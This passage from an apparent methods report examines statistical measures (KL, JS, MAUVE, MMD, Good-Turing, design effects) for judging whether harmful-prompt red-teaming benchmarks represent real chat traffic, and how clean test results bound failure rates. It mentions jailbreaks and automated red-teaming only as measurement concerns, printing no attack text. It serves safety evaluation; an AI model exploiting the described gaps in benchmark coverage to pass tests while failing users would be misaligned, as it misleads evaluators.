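Jensen-Shannon divergence runs from 0 to ln 2 (about 0.69) nats, or from 0 to 1 with logarithms to base 2. Steigerwald, Rudolph and colleagues (2026), in *GEMCo*, prefer it to KL because it is symmetric, bounded and finite even when a category is empty. Unlike KL, it does not distinguish missing prompts from surplus ones. The table compares the even set with a second set that has half its prompts on fraud, half on hate and none on self-harm.

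| Measure against 60/30/10 traffic | Even set | Set without self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| KL(traffic‖set) | 0.20 | infinite |
| KL(set‖traffic) | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| JS, in nats | 0.053 | 0.050 |
| ½ Σ\|*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ\| | 0.27 | 0.20 |

Only the first row exposes the gap. By the other three, the set without self-harm is closer to traffic than the even one.

The problem is worse for rare harms. If a set otherwise matches real traffic, removing a category with a small traffic share *p* produces a JS divergence of about *p*/2 in base 2. Self-harm makes up about 0.05% of WildChat turns, so omitting it would produce a divergence of about 0.00025, which is far too small to notice. Steigerwald and colleagues acknowledge that common categories dominate the measure, and they make no claim about rare ones.

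### Counting neighbours

Nearest-neighbour measures work on embeddings and need no categories. The evaluator draws a ball around each reference prompt, with a radius equal to the distance to its *k*-th nearest neighbour in the reference set, and a similar ball around each prompt in the set, using neighbours in that set. Four numbers follow:

- **Precision:** the share of the set's prompts that lie in at least one reference ball. A low value indicates surplus prompts.
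- **Density:** the number of reference balls that contain a prompt from the set, averaged over the set and divided by *k*. It can exceed 1.
- **Recall:** the share of reference prompts that lie in at least one ball around the set's prompts. A low value indicates missing prompts.
- **Coverage:** the share of reference balls that contain at least one prompt from the set.

This is coverage against a reference set, as defined earlier, except that the similarity threshold adapts to how crowded each region is.

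A small example on a line shows why each fault has two measures. The reference prompts lie at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the set has one prompt at 1 and a stray at 20, and *k* is 1. The set's two prompts are 19 apart, so each has a ball of radius 19. The ball around 1 contains the entire reference, so recall is 100%. The reference balls have a radius of 1, and only those around 0, 1 and 2 contain a prompt from the set, so coverage is 50%. Coverage is the safer measure of missing prompts because a stray in the set can't inflate it. A stray in the reference inflates precision in the same way that a stray in the set inflates recall. Density reduces this effect by counting how many balls contain each prompt.

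All four depend on the embedding model, and a prompt can count as covered because of its style. Mehri and colleagues reduce this problem by having a language model describe each user's behaviour and embedding the descriptions. When they embedded the raw conversations instead, all the simulators looked close to real users because the words and subjects were similar. An evaluator who wants to compare requests could embed a one-sentence statement of what each prompt asks for.

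### Distances between whole collections

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares average similarities. It takes two sets of embeddings and a kernel, which is a function that scores how similar two embeddings are:

MMD² = mean similarity within the set + mean similarity within the reference − 2 · mean similarity between them

If the collections match, all three averages are equal and the result is 0. With cosine similarity as the kernel, MMD is the distance between the average embeddings of the two collections, so it can be zero even when the collections differ. Suppose half the reference embeddings point north and half south, while half the set's embeddings point east and half west. Both averages are zero, and so is the MMD, although no prompt in one collection matches any in the other. A Gaussian kernel, which falls off quickly with distance, gives a nonzero MMD in this case. To see which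 prompts contribute to the MMD, the evaluator can subtract each prompt's mean similarity to the reference from its mean similarity to the set. The difference is positive in regions the set overrepresents and negative in regions it underrepresents.

The Wasserstein distance measures how far the points in one collection would have to move to match those in another. On a line, it can be calculated by sorting both collections and pairing their points in order. For the points 1, 2, 6 and 2, 3, 10, the gaps are 1, 1 and 4, the mean of their squares is 6, and the distance of order 2 is √6 ≈ 2.45. In hundreds of dimensions, finding the best pairing takes a lot of computation, so the sliced version projects all embeddings onto a random line, sorts them, and averages the squared distances over many lines. Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026) state in *SOL* that this takes about *n* log *n* steps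 per line for *n* points.

Sliced distances are small because projection shrinks the typical distance between two points in *d* dimensions by a factor of √*d*. For vectors of length 1 with 384 coordinates, the largest possible value is 2/√384, or about 0.10, so 0.02 is a substantial distance. Like MMD, the score rises with both missing and surplus prompts.

### MAUVE

*MAUVE* (2021) introduced a score of the same name for judging how close machine-written text is to human text. Researchers now also use it to compare collections of prompts. The calculation has four steps:

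1. Embed every text from both collections.
2. Sort all the embeddings together into clusters with k-means, and compute each collection's share of every cluster.
3. Mix the two lists of shares in varying proportions. For each mixture, compute the KL divergence from traffic to the mixture and from the set to the mixture.
4. Turn each divergence into a number between 0 and 1 with exp(−*c* · KL), where *c* is usually 5, plot the pairs as a curve, and take the area under it.

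A score of 1 means that the collections have identical cluster shares, and a score near 0 means that they have almost no clusters in common. The two axes of the curve measure missing and surplus prompts separately, but the area under the curve combines them. With the three harm categories from the earlier example as clusters, the even set and the set without self-harm both score 0.87.

### A classifier as a measure

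The last approach is to train a classifier to tell the two collections apart and test it on unseen prompts. If it is right only half the time on equal numbers from each collection, it has found no difference. The best possible accuracy is ½ + ½*D*, where *D* is half the summed difference in shares. A classifier that sees only the category could therefore reach 63% on the even set in the example, where *D* is 0.27.

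A classifier given the full text will often do much better, but for unimportant reasons. If every benchmark prompt is one sentence with a capital letter and no typing errors, these cues alone may separate the benchmark from chat traffic almost perfectly. A score of 99% therefore shows that the collections differ, but not that the difference matters. The evaluator needs to read the prompts that the classifier places most confidently, since these show what it relies on, then match the collections for length and format and repeat the test. Near-duplicates must also stay on the same side of the train-test split, or the classifier can succeed by memorizing them.

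| Measure | What goes in | What comes out | Separates missing from surplus? |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL, both directions | category or cluster shares | two numbers from 0 upwards | yes |
| JS | category or cluster shares | 0 (same) to 0.69 nats | no |
| Precision, recall, density, coverage | embeddings, *k* | three shares and a ratio | yes |
| MMD | embeddings, kernel | 0 (same) upwards | only prompt by prompt |
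| Sliced Wasserstein | embeddings | 0 (same) upwards | no |
| MAUVE | embeddings, number of clusters | 0 to 1 (same) | only in the curve |
| Classifier | texts or embeddings | accuracy, 50% (same) to 100% | only prompt by prompt |

### Baselines for reading a distance

None of these numbers can be interpreted on its own, because even two random samples of the same traffic differ. If an evaluator sorts two such samples of 440 prompts each into 44 equally common categories, chance alone will produce a KL divergence of about 0.1 nats on average, half the value in the example above.

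The first check is therefore to split the real data at random and compare the halves. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How to DP-fy Your Data*, a guide to privacy-preserving synthetic data, recommend doing this with MAUVE before anything else, and treating the result as the upper bound. The bound varies from one dataset to the next:

- Seegmiller and Preum, whose study of WildChat appears below, found 0.96 for random pairs of English prompt samples.
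- Steigerwald and colleagues found 0.94 for halves of a collection of counselling e-mails, but only 0.82 when they compared smaller samples of the counsellors' replies.

A score of 0.80 would be poor in the first case and nearly perfect in the last.

Steigerwald and colleagues give a detailed example of such a split, on a problem much like that of crowd-written prompts. They had 124 real German counselling conversations that they could not publish, and 86 substitutes that counsellors had invented or produced in role play. They divided the real conversations into random halves 1,000 times, keeping each conversation whole because messages from the same conversation resemble each other. They then computed the JS divergence between the halves for nine kinds of counsellor behaviour, which averaged 0.0016. The divergence between the substitutes and the real data was 0.0035, higher than in 96% of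 the splits.

They used two English counselling datasets as the other end of the scale. When they divided the messages more coarsely, the substitutes were 0.020 from the real data, while the English datasets were 0.27 and 0.31 away. The substitutes differ from the real data slightly more than chance would explain, but far less than a different kind of counselling corpus does.

The second check is to use equal sample sizes. Halves of 62 conversations are noisier than samples of 86 and 124, so the 1,000 splits made the gap look more like chance than it was. When Steigerwald and colleagues drew random samples of 86 and 124 from the real data, the mean divergence fell to 0.0009 and 95% of the values were below 0.0020, so 0.0035 is clearly beyond chance. Sample size also affects MAUVE. In the same project, replies from a model trained on the substitutes scored 0.74 against human replies with about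 162 on each side, and 0.91 with 325. Comparing 0.91 with the 0.82 from the smaller human samples would make the model seem to resemble the counsellors more than they resemble each other.

The third check is to repeat the measurement, because k-means starts from random centres and many samples are also drawn at random. *RankGen* (2022) lists five MAUVE scores for one text-generating model under one setting: 0.803, 0.778, 0.759, 0.785 and 0.768. A difference of 0.02 between two prompt sets, each measured once, would be well within this spread.

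Mehri and colleagues built a stricter baseline. For each real conversation, they looked for another WildChat conversation with a similar goal but a different user. For coding, the JS divergence between the two groups was 0.028, compared with 0.246 for the best simulator. This comparison holds the subject constant, so the remaining gap concerns behaviour. Their KL and JS values must be on different scales, because JS cannot exceed a quarter of the sum of the two KL divergences, and theirs does throughout. Values within one column can still be compared. Their ranking of simulators hardly changed with the number of clusters (rank correlations of 0.94 or more) and changed somewhat with the embedding model (0.80 to 0.97).

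### Faults of MAUVE

MAUVE's most serious problem for prompt sets is its sensitivity to length. When Steigerwald and colleagues split the real counselling e-mails at their median length, the short and long halves scored 0.060, compared with 0.940 for random halves. Both halves came from the same service and the same conversations. A low score between one-line benchmark prompts and long chat messages could therefore reflect little more than the difference in length.

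Length does not always explain the difference, and a matched sample can test whether it does. The role-played part of the substitutes scored 0.195 against the real e-mails. When Steigerwald and colleagues resampled the real e-mails to match the lengths of the role-played ones, the score was 0.196, so length did not explain the difference. They attribute it to the tone of the role play and to the case descriptions that several players shared.

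Weak embedding models cause the opposite error. *ACTG-ARL* (Hu, McKenna and colleagues, 2026) scored one synthetic dataset with several models and found that older, smaller ones produced higher scores. One of these was all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which was also used to count near-duplicates in AdvBench. A model that can't distinguish two kinds of text will place them in the same clusters, so the MAUVE score will indicate a good match. Using fewer clusters also raises the score.

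They also warn that common embedding models cut texts off after 75 to 256 tokens (word pieces) by default. One-line prompts fit, but long jailbreaks do not, and many have the request at the end. Two copies of the same jailbreak with different requests would get identical embeddings if the requests were cut off. Some versions of MAUVE instead use a language model's internal state at the last token. Kornhardt and colleagues found that this version did not detect random tokens substituted near the beginning of texts, so it may largely ignore a jailbreak's opening. Averaging over all tokens avoids this, but that score was already close to zero when they corrupted 10% of a text, and it could no longer separate moderate from severe damage. They propose a rival score, so they have an interest in finding these faults, but others had already reported the insensitivity to openings.

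*RankGen* states that MAUVE scores tend to fall as the number of texts grows, while Steigerwald and colleagues state that they rise. The number of clusters probably explains the difference. Steigerwald and colleagues always used 25, so adding texts only reduced noise. By default, MAUVE uses one cluster for every ten texts, so a larger sample also produces finer clusters, which lower the score. Kornhardt and colleagues found that, with this default, the score was still changing at 5,000 texts.

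Rankings can change with the length limit even when the baseline is stable. *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026) cut texts to five lengths between 128 and 1,024 tokens. Human text scored 0.94 to 0.95 against other human text at every length, but two GPT-2 models moved from sixth and seventh place to fourth and fifth when the limit rose from 384 to 512 tokens. A comparison of prompt sets should therefore fix the length limit in advance and report it.

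### Two benchmarks against a chat log

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied several of these measures to harmful prompts. Kaur examined how much a clean benchmark result can prove, which depends partly on whether the test prompts represent those seen in deployment. To check this, Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M. The comparison used all-MiniLM-L6-v2 embeddings and TF-IDF vectors, which weight each word by how often it occurs in a prompt and how rare it is elsewhere.

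| Comparison | TF-IDF | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity among benchmark prompts | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Similarity between benchmark prompts and traffic | 0.057 | 0.055 |

The benchmark prompts were 3.1 to 3.5 times as similar to each other as to the traffic. Kaur also computed sliced Wasserstein distance and MMD. The distances between the benchmarks and the traffic ranged from 0.014 to 0.020, and those between the two benchmarks from 0.014 to 0.022. Kaur concludes that the benchmarks sample a narrow, partly redundant region and do not together establish what deployment looks like.

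These benchmarks certainly don't resemble ordinary chat, since most people don't ask chatbots for bomb-making instructions. It is harder to tell whether the numbers reflect anything more than the benchmarks having one broad subject and the traffic having many.

A simple model suggests that they may not. Suppose that traffic consists of 20 equally common topics, and that the average similarity is 0.19 within a topic and 0.05 between topics. The average similarity between prompts on one topic and the traffic as a whole is then

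(0.19 + 19 × 0.05) / 20 = 0.057

Prompts on that topic are 3.3 times as similar to each other as to the traffic, which is within Kaur's range. But in this model they are a perfectly representative sample of one-twentieth of what users send. Questions about recipes or database queries could produce the same figures. The value of 0.05 is an assumption, chosen to be close to Kaur's result, but prompts on any narrow topic will be more similar to each other than to broad traffic.

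The distance between the benchmarks is no more informative. In the model, the average embeddings of two topics are about 1.4 times as far from each other as each is from the average of all traffic, because the traffic lies between them. Two harmless topics would therefore also fail to "triangulate" deployment. If anything, AdvBench and HarmBench are relatively closer together than two topics in the model, since they are roughly as far from each other as they are from the traffic.

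The additional distances aren't independent confirmation either, because they could follow almost entirely from Kaur's embedding figures. With cosine similarity, MMD² is the similarity within the benchmarks plus the similarity within the traffic minus twice the similarity between them. The similarity within the traffic can't be meaningfully below zero, so the embedding figures already imply an MMD² of at least 0.19 − 2 × 0.055 = 0.08. The sliced Wasserstein distance of order 2 can't be smaller than the distance between the average embeddings divided by √*d*. For 384 coordinates, that is √(0.08/384) = 0.014, the bottom of Kaur's range.

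Kaur's comparison lacks a narrow benign control, which would do much to explain the benchmarks' distance from real traffic. An evaluator could take about 500 harmless prompts on one subject, rewrite them as one-line instructions in the style of AdvBench, and measure their distance from the same 9,089 queries. If these prompts were as far from the queries as the benchmarks are, narrowness and format would explain the benchmarks' distance. If the benchmarks were clearly farther away, that would be evidence that they are unusual even for narrow datasets. The distance between two random samples of the traffic, matched in size to the benchmarks, would provide the missing low reference point.

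Kaur's more general argument does not depend on measurement. If a model fails only on a kind of prompt that is almost absent from the benchmark but makes up almost all of the traffic, it will pass the benchmark and fail most of its users. An evaluator therefore cannot infer anything about deployment from a clean result without an assumption that connects the two. This is correct, and measuring distance does not fully solve the problem. A model may refuse one prompt and answer another with nearly the same embedding, so even a very small distance between the benchmark and the traffic would not guarantee a similar failure rate.

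### All traffic, flagged traffic or deliberate attacks

Kaur states that LMSYS-Chat-1M represents ordinary use, which is only one part of the traffic a deployed model receives. The rest includes requests for misuse and deliberate attacks, and a benchmark may be close to these even if it is far from ordinary use. Kaur's proposed reporting template therefore includes a separate distance to each part.

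The right reference depends on the question. All traffic suits a test of whether a model refuses too much or an estimate of how often harm occurs overall. It is a poor reference for a harmful-prompt set, because nearly all of it is harmless and would count as missing from the set. Traffic that a moderation tool flags as harmful is the natural reference for checking whether a benchmark resembles the harmful requests people make. Deliberate attacks are the right reference for a worst-case test against skilled users. Kaur knows of no large public collection of them and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks. The jailbreaks in WildChat are a partial substitute, but many are copies of the same popular texts, so they mainly represent what circulates online.

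Flagging also biases the reference, because the reference then contains only what the tool recognises. On WildChat, at least one of two tools flagged about 10.4% of user turns, and OpenAI's tool flagged 58% of those. The reported categories for OpenAI's tool don't include fraud or cybercrime. HarmBench's cybercrime prompts would therefore look overrepresented against a reference built with that tool, however often users make such requests.

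The tool may also miss many harmful prompts, because it flags so little of the traffic. OpenAI's tool left about 94% of turns unflagged. If 1% of those were harmful, the reference would lack about one in seven harmful turns, even if every flagged turn were harmful. Reading a random sample of 1,000 unflagged turns would then uncover about ten harmful ones, enough to estimate roughly how many are missing and what they concern.

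The bias can also make a prompt set look closer to real harmful traffic than it is. Suppose a builder keeps only the generated prompts that a moderation model flags, and an evaluator uses the same model to select the reference traffic. Because both collections have been filtered the same way, the measured distance between them will be smaller than the distance from the prompt set to the traffic a person would judge harmful. The evaluator can avoid this by selecting the reference with a different tool or by using human labels on a sample.

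### Users, months and regions

People whose prompts appear in public logs chose to use the services that collected them, some for the free access and others to test models. People with something to hide had good reason to go elsewhere, so the logs may underrepresent serious misuse. Measuring a dataset's distance to such a log cannot reveal this gap, because those prompts were never logged.

Traffic varies a great deal even within one log. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) built 192 pairs of prompt collections from WildChat. They used the first message of each English conversation and compared samples of 1,000 prompts.

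| What differs between the two collections | Pairs | Mean MAUVE |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random samples) | 72 | 0.96 |
| User group | 56 | 0.61 |
| Time | 64 | 0.54 |
| Region | 72 | 0.05 |

The random pairs are a baseline and are not counted among the 192. Seegmiller and Preum sorted the prompts by date into 12 periods between April 2023 and May 2024 and compared each period with earlier ones. Similarity fell as the time between periods grew. They grouped users by when they first appeared in the log and how many prompts they sent per day, treating each IP address as one user. The regions are nine cities or states, such as California, Paris and Tokyo.

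A reading of 90 pairs of prompts suggested that later prompts tended to be longer, with detailed instructions on format, while earlier ones were more casual. Heavy users often sent the same template many times, so a reference that samples prompts at random gives these users far more weight than one that samples users first and then takes one prompt from each.

The regional score of 0.05 may partly reflect differences in language, because the English filter let some other languages through: one of the example prompts from Paris is in French. Steigerwald and colleagues found a similar score between short and long e-mails from one source, so differences in length could also account for much of the regional gap, as could a few heavy users in a region. MAUVE also can't show how large a difference is when the score is this close to zero.

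The other measures in the study show smaller shifts. The Δ-score, which estimates how well one collection represents another, is 0.5 if there is no shift. With Llama3-8B, one of three language models used to compute it, the Δ-score between time periods was 0.496, almost no shift, while MAUVE was 0.51 for the same pairs. Between regions, the Δ-score with the same model was 0.36, a clear drop but not a near-total separation. Regions differ most on every measure, but the size of each shift depends on the measure used.

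A larger distance also does not always mean a larger effect. Seegmiller and Preum compared the answers of models trained on one collection with those of models trained on data like the test prompts. After a shift in time, the former lost 44% of the comparisons and won 37%. After a shift in user group, they lost about 87%, although that shift was smaller as measured by MAUVE.

A distance to "real traffic" is therefore a distance to particular users in a particular period. Kaur's reference dates from April to August 2023, three years before the paper appeared, and comes from a single website. Kaur's broad finding would surely hold with a newer log, since AdvBench would not resemble the ordinary traffic of 2026 either, but finer claims may not. If a harmful-prompt set scored 0.5 on MAUVE against one month of flagged traffic, that month could have been unusual, so the evaluator would need to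 know how far the flagged traffic of other months was from it. The 192 pairs don't measure this, because they compare all English prompts, and only a small part of those are flagged.

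## Correcting for sample size, prompt length and repetition

Two datasets may get different diversity scores because they differ in the number or length of their prompts, rather than in what the prompts ask. Repetition is also a problem in testing, because a hundred rewordings of one request reveal less about a model than a hundred different requests. The standard corrections come mostly from ecology and survey statistics.

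### Why the number of prompts changes the score

Suppose a source produces 100 kinds of request equally often. A random sample of *n* prompts misses each kind with probability 0.99ⁿ, so it contains 100 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ) kinds on average.

| | 100 prompts | 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 63 | 100 |
| Different requests per prompt | 0.63 | 0.10 |

The larger sample has a higher count but a much lower ratio, although both samples come from the same source. Cluster counts and category coverage also rise with sample size, while distinct-n and the type-token ratio fall. Dividing a count by the number of prompts doesn't correct for size, because the count levels off as the number of prompts keeps growing.

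When near-duplicates are linked into clusters, the number of clusters can fall as the set grows, because a new prompt that lies between two clusters joins them. To compare two sets, an evaluator should pool them, cluster the pool once and use those cluster labels in every later calculation.

### Rarefaction

Ecologists compare samples of different sizes by rarefaction, which reduces them to a common size. The evaluator draws *m* prompts at random from each set, counts the clusters among them, and averages over many draws. The average also has an exact formula:

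expected clusters in *m* prompts = Σᵢ [1 − C(*n* − *n*ᵢ, *m*) / C(*n*, *m*)]

*n*ᵢ is the number of prompts in cluster *i*, and C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the chance that the draw includes no prompts from cluster *i*.

In *CoFiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied rarefaction to the output of automated red teaming. They shuffled each method's successful attacks 80 times, counted the distinct tactics seen up to each attack, and averaged the counts across shuffles. With equal numbers of successes, their own method's output contained 1.6 to 2.0 times as many tactics as the main rival's. Without this matching, a method could have had a higher count merely because more of its attacks succeeded.

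When two sets are compared at the same sample size, the size chosen can determine which one has more kinds of request. Suppose source A produces ten equally common kinds, while source B produces one kind 70% of the time and 30 other kinds 1% of the time each. Ten prompts contain on average about 6.5 kinds if drawn from A and 3.9 if drawn from B, but a hundred prompts contain about 10 from A and 20 from B. Plotting the number of kinds against sample size avoids having to choose a single size.

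### Good-Turing coverage and the Chao1 estimate

Rarefaction discards data from the larger set and doesn't estimate what both sets have missed. Two other methods do this from the rarest clusters. Let *S* be the number of clusters found, *f*₁ the number with exactly one prompt (singletons) and *f*₂ the number with exactly two (doubletons):

Good-Turing coverage = 1 − *f*₁ / *n*

Chao1 = *S* + *f*₁² / (2*f*₂)

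If 100 prompts form 30 clusters, of which 12 contain one prompt (singletons) and 6 contain two (doubletons), coverage is 1 − 12/100 = 0.88. Chao1 is 30 + 144/12 = 42, so the source can produce an estimated 12 more kinds of request.

The coverage formula comes from imagining each of the 100 prompts as the last one collected. That prompt would have been new only if none of the other 99 were of its kind, which is true of the 12 singletons. The next prompt from the same source should therefore have about a 12% chance of being new.

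The 30 clusters are 71% of the estimated 42 kinds, but they account for 88% of what the source produces, because the missing kinds are rare. Good-Turing coverage differs from the category coverage used earlier because it measures how much of the source's own output is covered, weighting each kind by its frequency. It doesn't account for severity, so the missing 12% could be mild insults or requests for nerve agents.

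Chao1 is best understood as a minimum estimate. *STADS* (2018), which treats software testing as a search for new species, describes a closely related estimator as a lower bound. It is unbiased only if the unseen kinds and the singletons are about equally easy to find. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes how two statisticians used similar reasoning to estimate that Shakespeare knew at least 35,000 words he never used, treating his works as a sample of his vocabulary.

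Small sets give imprecise estimates. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee for independent draws from any source. With probability 1 − γ, the estimated chance of a new item differs from the true chance by at most 1/*n* + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ)/*n*). At 95% confidence, this bound is 0.05 for 10,000 prompts but 0.52 for 100, which is too large to be useful. Typical errors are smaller than the bound. A common large-sample approximation for the standard error, √(*f*₁ + 2*f*₂ − *f*₁²/*n*)/*n*, gives 0.05 in the example, for a 95% interval from about 0.79 to 0.97.

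Such an interval is valid only if the builder fixed the sample size in advance. Someone who checks the coverage after every batch and stops once it looks good enough will tend to stop when chance has made it look too high. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound that stays valid however often the tester checks it. The paper tests the bound on records of coding agents, with failures sorted into 538 kinds. At the start, the true probability that a session would contain a new kind of failure was only about 15%, but it took about 3,000 sessions on average to show, at 95% confidence, that it had fallen below 10%.

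No published work appears to apply Good-Turing coverage or Chao1 to a set of harmful prompts. Related methods have been used in software testing and for coding agents. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies Good-Turing estimation to sensor data, and *Mark-Evaluate* (2020) adapts methods for estimating animal populations to score generated text. Song and colleagues come closest with rarefaction, which compares samples but doesn't estimate what they missed.

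### Sets that are not random samples

Both estimators assume that the prompts are independent random draws from one source. A random sample of logged conversations roughly meets this assumption, although the prompts are less independent when heavy users resend a template. Most harmful-prompt sets are far from meeting it, so the estimates reflect how the builder assembled the set.

SORRY-Bench has ten prompts in each of 44 categories, so no category is a singleton (a kind with only one prompt). Its Good-Turing coverage is therefore 100% and its Chao1 estimate is 44, regardless of what its builders left out. Removing duplicates lowers coverage and raises the estimate. If the 100 prompts that remain are all singletons, coverage is 0. When no kind has exactly two prompts, *STADS* replaces the second term of the estimate with *f*₁(*f*₁ − 1)/2, so the estimate is 100 + 4,950 = 5,050 kinds. The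 evaluator should therefore use the raw prompts from before any filtering or balancing, but builders rarely publish them.

The clustering method also affects the result. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) points out that clustering by wording puts paraphrases in separate clusters, which inflates the number of singletons and the apparent chance of finding something new.

When near-duplicate prompts are linked into clusters, Good-Turing coverage equals the near-duplicate share, because a prompt without a link is a singleton. AdvBench's near-duplicate share is about 89% at a threshold of 0.85, so if its prompts were independent draws, its generator had only about an 11% chance of producing something new next. This estimate excludes harms that the generator would never write about, and it does not carry over to a different model or to the same model with other seed examples.

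Crowd-written prompts are not independent because each worker tends to return to the same ideas. The workers are also a poor sample of users. Ponomareva and colleagues expect contractors who talk to a voice assistant to speak more uniformly and censor themselves more than real users would. Counting workers instead of prompts can correct for the dependence between prompts. *STADS* uses an estimator called Chao2 for test inputs that can each reveal several species, and the same estimator applies to workers who each write several prompts. The formula stays the same, but *f*₁ becomes the number of clusters that only one worker contributed to and *f*₂ the number that exactly two did.

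Suppose that, in the example, each of the six doubletons came from one worker who had the same idea twice. Suppose also that three of the larger clusters each have exactly two contributors and the rest have three or more. Then 18 clusters have one contributor (the 12 singletons and the six doubletons) and three have two, so the estimate doubles from 42 to 30 + 18²/(2 × 3) = 84. The original estimate was lower because it treated workers' repetition of their own ideas as evidence that the source was nearly exhausted.

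Correcting for differences between workers and users is harder. When a test sample differs from deployment, Li and colleagues weight each observation by its prompt's frequency in deployment divided by its frequency in the test. This ratio must be known and bounded. A tester who deliberately drew ten times as many self-harm prompts from a log knows the ratio, but nobody knows how much more likely a recruited worker is than a real user to write a given prompt.

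### Prompt length

Longer prompts lower the word measures, as larger sets do, because more words mean more repeated words. Adding "please answer in full detail" to both prompts in the lock pair lowers their type-token ratio from 13/14 = 0.93 to 18/24 = 0.75, although the requests haven't changed. HD-D, the variant for texts of different lengths, applies rarefaction to words by using the expected number of different words in a random draw of fixed size, usually 42 words. For distinct-n, the evaluator can likewise draw the same number of n-grams from each set.

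Longer prompts can raise or lower embedding similarity. They can include more specific details, which make them less alike, but also more shared text, such as a role-play frame, which makes them more alike. Many embedding models also average one vector per token, which can make even unrelated prompts more similar as they get longer. Suppose each vector is the sum of a part common to all English text, with squared length 1, and a random part with squared length 20. Averaging over *L* tokens shrinks the squared length of the random part to 20/*L*, so two unrelated prompts have a similarity of about 1/(1 + 20/*L*). This is 0.33 for 10 tokens and 0.83 for 100. Training reduces the effect in real models, but an evaluator can check for it by plotting the similarity of unrelated prompts against their length.

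If two sets differ in length as much as some of the five benchmarks that Bennion and colleagues clustered, the evaluator should compare samples matched for length:

1. Count the tokens in every prompt with the same tokenizer.
2. Sort the prompts into length bands, such as up to 15 tokens, 16 to 50, 51 to 200, and over 200.
3. In each band, find which set has fewer prompts and draw that number from both sets.
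4. Compute the score on the two samples, then repeat with new draws.

If one set has 400 short and 100 long prompts and the other has the reverse, matching by length gives a sample of 100 short and 100 long prompts from each. This also equalises the number of prompts, but it leaves out 600 of the 1,000, and the result applies only to lengths that both sets contain. Cutting every prompt to the same length would keep them all, but it could remove the request from a long jailbreak.

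Matching samples by prompt length can also hide a real difference between datasets. Role-play prompts, for example, are long because of the tactic they use, so length-matched samples may have more similar tactics than the full datasets do. Reporting the score before and after matching shows how much of the difference is associated with length.

### The design effect

If a model refuses one phrasing of a request, it will probably refuse most of the others, so another phrasing adds less information than a new request. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

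design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) · ρ

effective sample size = *n* / design effect

Here *m* is the number of prompts in each cluster and ρ is the intra-cluster correlation, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines as the share of total variance in outcomes that lies between clusters. ρ is 1 if all prompts in a cluster have the same outcome and 0 if belonging to a cluster makes no difference to the outcome.

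With clusters of 25 prompts and a within-cluster correlation of ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4. A set of 500 prompts then carries as much information as 147 independent ones, and confidence intervals are √3.4 = 1.84 times as wide. Adding more phrasings to a cluster soon adds little information. A cluster of 25 is equivalent to 7.4 independent prompts and a cluster of 100 to 9.2, and the limit for a cluster of any size is 1/ρ = 10.

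The correlation depends on the test and the model, and published values for harmful prompts are hard to find. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, had four models answer 120 prompts five times each. The correlation among the 20 answers to a prompt was 0.258, which reduced the effective sample size from 2,400 answers to 407. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found practically no loss of effective sample size in votes from Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, because users there rarely submit the same prompt. That analysis grouped votes by prompt, so it could have missed correlation between paraphrases.

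When clusters differ in size, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* describes the average size as a reasonable value for *m*. That value is too small if a few clusters contain most of the data. The 324 workers behind Anthropic's red-team data made an average of 120 attempts each, but about 50 of them made 80% of the attempts, or roughly 620 each. For a simple average over all attempts, the right value of *m* is the mean cluster size weighted by size, Σ*m*²/Σ*m*, which is at least 500 here. If the correlation between one worker's attempts is just 0.01, the effective sample size for the 38,961 attempts is about 17,800 using the plain mean cluster size and about 6,500 using the weighted one.

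### Zero failures in a repetitive test

If a model fails on none of *n* independent prompts, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit for its failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*. For 500 prompts, this limit is 0.6%. With the effective sample of 147, it is 2.0%. Kaur regards using the effective sample size in this formula as a rough heuristic and recommends a beta-binomial model, which draws each cluster's failure rate from a beta distribution. The table applies several assumptions to 20 clusters of 25 prompts.

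| Assumption | Upper limit after zero failures in 500 |
|---|---|
| All prompts independent | 0.6% |
| Beta-binomial, ρ = 0.1 | 1.2% |
| Some clusters share one failure rate, the rest never fail, ρ = 0.1 | 1.7% |
| Effective sample of 147, ρ = 0.1 | 2.0% |
| Same outcome throughout each cluster, ρ = 1 | 13.9% |

The three middle rows have the same correlation but different limits, so the limit after a clean result does not depend on ρ alone. In each of these rows, the limit is two to three times as high as it would be for independent prompts. Clustering also makes clean results more common. A model that fails on one prompt in 1,000 would pass all 500 independent prompts 61% of the time, but it would pass the clustered test 78% of the time under the beta-binomial model.

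An evaluator can't estimate the correlation, ρ, from a test without failures. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calculates a clustered standard error by adding up products of the scores' deviations from the mean within each cluster. If every score is the same, every deviation is 0, and so is the standard error. The evaluator has to estimate ρ from other models that failed on some of the same prompts, or report the limit for several values of ρ. Even with failures, a test may have too few clusters. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that clustered standard errors then come out too small, and that pilot studies are usually too small to estimate the correlation precisely.

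The similarity between prompts could be used in place of the correlation. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) does this by using the overlap between each pair's components to calculate an effective number of jailbreaks. This discounts near-duplicates, but prompts with similar content can have different outcomes.

Sampling several answers to each prompt adds another layer of clustering. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful output on four of 328 prompts. The developers sampled five answers per prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't report how many were harmful. The failure rate per prompt can be calculated from its figures (95% interval 0.33% to 3.09%), but the rate per answer, which is what users would experience, cannot.

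### What a diversity report should state

A reader can't interpret or reproduce a diversity score without at least seven pieces of information:

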